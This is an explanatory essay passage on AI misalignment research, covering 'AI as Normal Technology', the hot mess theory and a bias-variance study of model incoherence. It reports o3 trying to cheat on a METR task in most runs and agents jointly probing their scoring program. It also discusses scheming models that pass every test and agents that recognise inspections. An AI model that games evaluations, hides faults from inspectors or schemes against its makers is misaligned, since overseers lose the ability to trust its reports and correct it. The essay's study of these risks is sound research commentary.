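Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations stay in control of it.

One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, where that information was in the records, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. This is an accident in the 2016 sense, though the tool is nothing like a maximizer.

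Narayanan and Kapoor thought discussions of control focused too much on two extremes: trusting the model to behave well, and having a person approve every action. They recommended the methods in between, many of which come from system safety and computer security. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when a measurement passes a limit. "Least privilege" means giving a system only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible.

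Narayanan and Kapoor judge safety research by whether it makes accidents less likely. Researchers haven't found a way to guarantee that a superintelligent machine will share human values, but their work has produced plenty of useful ideas by this more modest standard. Two of the ideas in the essay would fit under scalable oversight: systems that learn when to refer a decision to a person, and simple, reliable AI systems that supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor leave most of the responsibility for accidents with developers and companies that use AI, and they expect the market to punish many careless ones. For example, Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads in self-driving cars, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

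This optimism depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who have AI to help them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes a different step, arguing that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so gradual effects don't establish continuity with past technologies. Least privilege is good advice whoever is right, but the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that even leading developers have trouble following it.

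### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, gave a different reason to doubt the maximizer in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He thought people who feared a misaligned superintelligence usually assumed that a smarter machine would also pursue its goal more consistently. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. When a language model misbehaves, he wrote, what it does often depends on minor details of wording or on chance.

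He tested his theory with a small survey of 14 people he knew, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also written the list of organisms, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked these six how well each one's behaviour could be explained "as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", and how far it was from being a hot mess. None of the 14 knew the hypothesis.

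Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), those rated smarter tended to be rated less coherent. Machine-learning models were also rated far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

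The survey measures opinions, which could have other explanations. A thermostat seems perfectly coherent because it does only one thing, but it will keep heating a room with the window open. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, and only seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions. Critics added that a company needs some intelligence or coherence to become well known. If companies with neither never get onto the survey's list, the two qualities could look opposed among the rest even if they were unrelated.

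Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherent AI to cause harm the way industrial accidents or misinformation do. He thought this harm was less likely to surprise people, because the incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development. He also urged researchers to test their fears with experiments, much as Amodei had in 2016.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Three years later Sohl-Dickstein helped to replace the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same models on the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

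error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose two models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions many times. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. Model A always gets the same two wrong, while Model B gets each question wrong at random in one run out of five.

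| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, consistently wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B, erratic | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Model B's average score on every question is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the target, so its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04. Averaging its answers over four runs cuts the variance to 0.04 and the error to 0.08. Averaging doesn't reduce model A's error, because its runs are all alike.

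In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models at the time, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA for science and MMLU for general knowledge, and SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software and automatic tests score the result. Other questions covered matters such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. On one of these, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run.

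### Longer reasoning, harder tasks and larger models

Models were more erratic when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. For every model and task the researchers measured, error incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning on average. Those questions were also harder. Consistent mistakes became more common on them, but variance grew faster.

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. This is the paper's strongest evidence, though it doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic answers. A model may reason for longer on the runs where it is already confused. That explanation fits the effect of larger reasoning budgets, which made models more accurate and, except for Sonnet 4, slightly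 less incoherent.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance there. The researchers called this last trend noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models didn't.

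The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go before they could reliably follow a long path there. These models had at most about 5 million parameters and worked in four dimensions, so the experiment is very different from an AI running a company.

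Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary of the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

Repeating a task can reduce this kind of error. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. But an operator can't average several attempts at running a reactor, because some actions are irreversible.

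### Objections to the hot mess paper

Some readers thought the researchers had overstated their results. In the abstract, the researchers emphasise that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. One critic answered that incoherence stayed the same or fell in most of the experiments on model size. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. One of the researchers replied that incoherence clearly increased with intelligence in two of their three main comparisons, the survey and the imitation of an optimizer. That is true, but those two comparisons tell us the least about deployed models. He also admitted that the blog post about the paper had been sloppy, and the researchers revised it. They now fairly describe the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent".

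A more basic objection is that variance on test questions is weak evidence about goals. A model that doesn't know the answer to a science question may guess differently each time, but those guesses don't show what it would do with power over people. The ratio also ignores the size of the errors. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error incoherence of 99.9%, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error incoherence of 0.

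The researcher replied that he would still prefer the first model, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary between runs and over time. He added that a model that schemes against its makers would count as biased, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That holds only if the scheming affects the outcomes researchers measure, because a schemer that answers every test question correctly adds nothing to either bias or variance.

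Critics also pointed out that developers are working hard to make AI coherent over long periods, because companies want agents that can finish projects lasting days. The reply was that developers are trying to reduce total error and aren't deliberately changing how it divides into bias and variance. An agent could get much better at long projects while its remaining failures stayed erratic. This is a reasonable defence of the measurement, but it also means that the measurement can't show how often a capable agent will fail.

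Lastly, a system that is good at achieving outcomes may be dangerous however untidy it is. People are a hot mess, yet they build roads and helicopters and have far more influence over their surroundings than any other animal. Sohl-Dickstein had partly conceded this in 2023, when he wrote that effective capability is roughly

total capability × the share applied coherently.

A less coherent agent can still be more effective if it is capable enough. If effectiveness is capability multiplied by the share of it applied coherently, an agent with a capability of 10 and 80% coherence scores 8, while one with a capability of 100 and only 30% coherence scores 30. Some critics therefore said that a human level of coherence was enough to worry them, and that they had never expected AI to be more coherent than people.

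The two sides also disagree about evidence, much as Steinhardt's Engineering and Philosophy camps do. The researcher who replied trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. His critics doubt that trends in exam answers continue into situations where an AI could gain by deceiving people. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the critics some support, though it is only one incident. Hundreds of agents worked together on a long, purposeful search for information about their scoring program, which is very different from the example of an operator distracted by poetry.

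### Why the advice points to reward hacking

Although Hägele and colleagues expect erratic failures, they wrote that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking and goal misspecification. Their reasoning divides bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first part of the bias, bias_mesa, is the gap between what the model does on average and what its training objective rewards. The second, bias_spec, is the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that as models become more capable, variance and bias_mesa will both approach zero. Where the objective is poor, bias_spec would then account for most of the remaining error.

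If the robot carrying a box past a vase breaks the vase in a share q of its runs, for example, its error is q, its bias² is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error incoherence is 1 − q. Early in training, a robot whose objective ignores vases might break the vase in 70% of runs, for an incoherence of 0.3. Further training removes the lucky misses until the robot breaks the vase every time, and its incoherence falls to 0.

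A robot that values the vase but fails to detect it in 5% of runs has an incoherence of 0.95. If better perception lowers breakages to 1% of runs, the incoherence rises to 0.99. As robots get more skilled, their failures therefore become more consistent if the objective is wrong, and rarer but more erratic if it is right.

Hägele and colleagues believed that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, so almost all of their evidence concerns the second kind of robot. Their prediction of industrial accidents is best supported for systems with a good objective. Their own argument implies that systems with a bad objective would fail in the consistent ways that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. METR's tests of o3 fit this account. On the task where o3 tried to cheat in 16 of 20 runs, the error incoherence is only 0.2 if cheating counts as the error.

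### Priorities under each picture

The table compares what each of the five problems would mean if most serious failures were erratic and if most were coherent.

| Problem | If failures are mostly erratic | If failures are mostly coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Loses weight: a penalty doesn't help an agent that isn't weighing consequences | Gains weight: the agent does the same damage whenever it pays |
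| Reward hacking | Loses weight, unless the objective is poor | Gains the most weight |
| Scalable oversight | Needed to catch rare faults | Needed to catch faults the agent may hide |
| Safe exploration | Gains weight: any single action may be the bad one | Loses weight, except for keeping the agent contained |
| Distributional shift | Gains weight: confusion is likelier in unfamiliar situations | Matters mainly through goal misgeneralization |

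Scalable oversight matters whether a system fails at random or coherently pursues the wrong goal, but the two cases need different methods. An inspector needs to watch about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a random fault that occurs in 1% of them. A coherent agent that recognises inspections could pass all 300, so overseers would need methods such as debate, or tests that the agent can't tell from real use.

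Erratic failures can be as serious as consistent ones. A consistent fault in an ordinary product usually shows up early, and developers can fix it once for every copy. An erratic fault may first appear after release, in an action that nobody can undo. Fail-safes, limited access and reversible actions protect against erratic faults even if nobody predicted the mistake. They also slow down an agent with a bad goal, but less reliably, because the agent may look for ways around them.

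In a short ethics statement, the hot mess paper suggests more attention to preventing unpredictable accidents, but the main remedies it tests are averaging several answers and letting models reason for longer. Research on safe exploration and distributional shift would benefit most from the paper's prediction, but the paper gives researchers on those problems little new to work with.

### Was the 2016 agenda an ancestor?

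Hägele and colleagues don't cite *Concrete Problems*, and Sohl-Dickstein's essay doesn't mention it. Both start from the argument they are testing. The paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the 2019 work on learned optimization for the fear that a capable agent will pursue the wrong goal. The essay refers readers to the researcher Katja Grace for more on the assumption that advanced AI will be coherent.

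The two groups were still connected. Hägele and colleagues took their formula for splitting errors on multiple-choice questions from a 2020 paper that Steinhardt co-wrote, and their safety questions from a collection that Amodei and Olah had worked on. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate with Christiano and Amodei, commented on drafts of Sohl-Dickstein's essay. But the hot mess researchers seem to have reached their advice about reward hacking independently, by asking which errors would be left once a model had become good at everything else.
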